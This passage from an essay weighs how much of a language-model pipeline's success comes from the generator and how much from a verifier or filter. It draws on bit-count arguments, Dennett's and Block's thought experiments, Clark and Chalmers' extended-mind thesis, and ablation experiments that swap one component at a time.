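Choosing one candidate from a million supplies at most 20 bits of information. Even a perfect filter would have to check about $10^{470}$ random texts on average to find the right one.

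This exaggerates the difficulty, because many different texts may be correct. If any of ten tokens is acceptable at each position, there are $10^{100}$ correct texts, and the requirement falls by 332 bits to 1,229. With a thousand acceptable tokens at each position, it is still 564 bits. For one random text in a million to be correct, about 43,500 of the 50,000 tokens would have to be acceptable at every position, which is not true of any proof or program.

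More generally, let $q$ be the share of random texts that are correct, and $p$ the probability that one sample from the model is correct. Then

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q} = \log_2\frac{p}{q} + \log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

The left side is the total narrowing required. On the right, $\log_2(p/q)$ is the part the model has done, and $\log_2(1/p)$ is the part left for the filter. In the example with ten acceptable tokens, a model that is right once in a million samples has done 1,209 of the 1,229 bits. If it is right 5% of the time, 4.3 bits remain for the filter.

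The calculation doesn't apply to very short answers, such as those on the AIME. A filter with the answer key could easily find these among random numbers, but it couldn't find a page of correct working in random text.

It also doesn't apply if the filter can accept or reject each token as it is generated. Such a filter could reject draws until the right first token came up, keep it, and do the same for each later token. It would need about 50,000 draws per token, or 5 million in all, and would supply all 1,561 bits itself. But to do that for one particular text, it would already have to have the text.

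Dennett also uses cumulative selection to explain how Hamlet came to exist. He cites the writer William Poundstone, who put the chance of a monkey typing the play at 1 in 50, multiplied by itself 150,000 times. That is about 850,000 bits, far more than any single choice could supply. Dennett argues that evolution preserves small lucky accidents and builds on them, which eventually produced Shakespeare.

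A filter that picks one proof or program from a million finished candidates supplies only about 20 bits, too few to have found the answer in noise. Those who credit the chooser can accept this, because the number of bits in a choice doesn't measure its merit. Dennett imagines a library of all possible books a million characters long, written in a set of 100 characters. Each book differs from about 100 million others by a single character. Finding and correcting one typo can therefore take 27 bits, more than choosing one program from a million, but nobody would call the proofreader the author. Dennett adds that a small change can sometimes send a work in a new direction. The last 20 bits may likewise be the difference between a useless pile of programs and one that works.

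That is a good reason to credit the filter with making the pipeline reliable, but not with writing the program.

The calculation also doesn't show where the model's narrowing came from. A model that has seen Hamlet many times in training may reproduce a famous speech almost every time. By the formula, it has narrowed the possible outputs enormously, even though it has only remembered the speech. The calculation therefore rules out noise without showing that the model reasoned.

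### How the answer came about

Dennett addresses this problem with a thought experiment in which Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called Spamlet. If the finished text was already in Spakesheare's memory, Frankenstein is the author, and running the text through a spell-checker first would hardly change that. If Frankenstein instead supplied only a stock of artificial memories and a strong wish to write a play, and Spakesheare then combined ideas, criticised them and threw most of them away, the printed play could be the same, but Frankenstein would have left most of the work of composing it to Spakesheare.

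In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a similar idea to argue that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. His machine works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible.
2. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next sentence.
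3. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and continues in the same way.

The machine would always give a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games look brilliant, but he doesn't need to understand chess.

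Block claims only that some ways of producing an answer, such as looking it up, don't count as intelligent. He doesn't demand that a machine think as people do, and he would accept that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent.

Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though it owed its abilities to its designers, just as children have their own intelligence despite their parents' contribution. The machine in his thought experiment is different because someone wrote each of its replies in advance for that exact conversation. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether the answer was in its training data. Some cases are in between. When three systems adapted Schwartz's proof about Möbius bands to a new setting, the central idea came from a published paper, but the adapted version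 didn't.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows this. He compares the machine to a man reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering to him, since it only says what its programmers told it to say. But the woman who hears the poetry can't tell from the words alone that there is a whisperer. To find out, she would have to learn how the words came about, which is what Block says matters.

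The best-known objection to Block's machine is its size. Block estimates that an hour of conversation allows roughly $10^{1500}$ sensible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair answer, but it limits what his argument shows about real systems. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store at most $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it can't hold a reply to every conversation. If it solves many problems that are new to it, it isn't just looking up complete answers.

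A language model could still be looking up parts of its answers. Block suggests that a hybrid with "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks" might do as well as most people in an hour's conversation. Kambhampati similarly suspects that models retrieve something close to the answer and adapt it, which is harder to rule out than pure lookup. Reading the answer is not enough to rule it out, but testing the model on new problems and experimenting with changes to its reasoning trace both help.

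### When the checker is part of the reasoner

Block looks inside a system to see how it works, which requires first deciding where the system ends. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that a person's mind doesn't have to end at the skull. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the thinking.

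Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address of a museum in his notebook and goes there. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the address even before he looked, just as someone with a normal memory believes it before recalling it. They count the address as a belief because Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily use it and automatically trusts what is written in it. He had also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They would be much less willing to say the same of information in a guidebook he consulted once.

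By this standard, a harness that sends every proof to Lean and returns the errors to the model is a good candidate for a single reasoning system, because the errors influence the model's next proof, which Lean then checks. AlphaCode's hidden tests are a poor candidate, because they check the submissions without influencing what the model writes. A referee who reads a proof once after the system has finished is more like the guidebook.

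The obvious objection is that Lean is too easy to remove. The model always has its own abilities, while the checker is optional. Clark and Chalmers take this objection seriously and agree that the portable abilities are interesting in their own right, but they reply that the connection only has to be reliable. Brains also fail at times, as when people are drunk or asleep, and a memory module plugged into a brain would be part of the person's thinking while it was connected.

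A critic who thinks a pocket calculator is only a tool can also apply Clark and Chalmers's principle in reverse, and say that a calculator implanted in the head would be only a tool too. They would answer that the critic needs to point to a difference that matters, and that their own description gives simpler explanations of what people do. I don't think this settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which differences matter.

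We may not need to settle whether selecting is part of reasoning to judge language models. We can say that the model and Lean reason together and still ask how well the model would do without Lean. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can be part of someone's mind, if there is enough trust and reliance. OpenAI's staff told the model which strategies to retry in the February round of First Proof, so they and the model might count as one reasoner, but describing them that way wouldn't show what the model contributed.

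### Replacing one part at a time

Researchers can find out what the generator and the filter each contribute by replacing one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose a pipeline draws 100 independent candidates from a model that is right 5% of the time on a long proof and 60% of the time on a four-option question.

| Generator | Final filter | Success on the proof | Success on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
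| Model | Perfect | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| Model | Random pick | 5% | 60% |
| Random output | Perfect | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Random output | Random pick | almost 0% | 25% |

Replacing either part ruins the result on the proof, so the success can't be divided into a percentage for each. Random guesses do as well as the model on the question when the filter is perfect, so in that case the pipeline's score is no evidence about the model.

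Some of the earlier experiments were partial versions of this test. Valmeekam's group kept the planner LPG fixed and replaced GPT-4's draft plans with random and empty ones. The Selection Increment for video questions keeps the verifier fixed and removes the candidates.

The result of replacing the model depends on what replaces it. An equally good model would leave the score unchanged, even though the pipeline needs a good generator. A program that returns the most similar solution in the training data would better separate reasoning from memory. If the pipeline succeeds just as often with that program, its success doesn't require the model to reason. If it succeeds less often, the model may be reasoning, or may just be better at retrieving and adapting what it has seen.

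The test also shows only that the result depends on a component. This doesn't establish that the component is part of the reasoning, since the result depends on the power supply too. The test doesn't show how a component works either. If Block's lookup machine replaced an intelligent person in a conversation, the replies could be just as good, even though the machine only looks them up.

The biggest problem arises when the generator and the filter exchange information. If researchers replace Lean with a checker that only returns yes or no, the model gets different prompts and writes different proofs, so they haven't held the generator fixed. They could record the candidates from the original run and give the same ones to another filter. This isolates the final choice, but Lean's messages have already influenced the recorded candidates.

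Another option is to hide the messages but keep Lean as the final check. When Acharya and colleagues did this with VERITAS, it proved only a few theorems fewer, but that version still used Lean's output to repair proofs.

During training, the part that generates answers and the part that checks them can influence each other. The scorer that Cobbe and colleagues used had learned from the generator's own solutions, so it might score another model's solutions less accurately. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from the checker and keeps what it learned after the checker is removed. To measure the checker's contribution, researchers would have to train the model again with a different checker.
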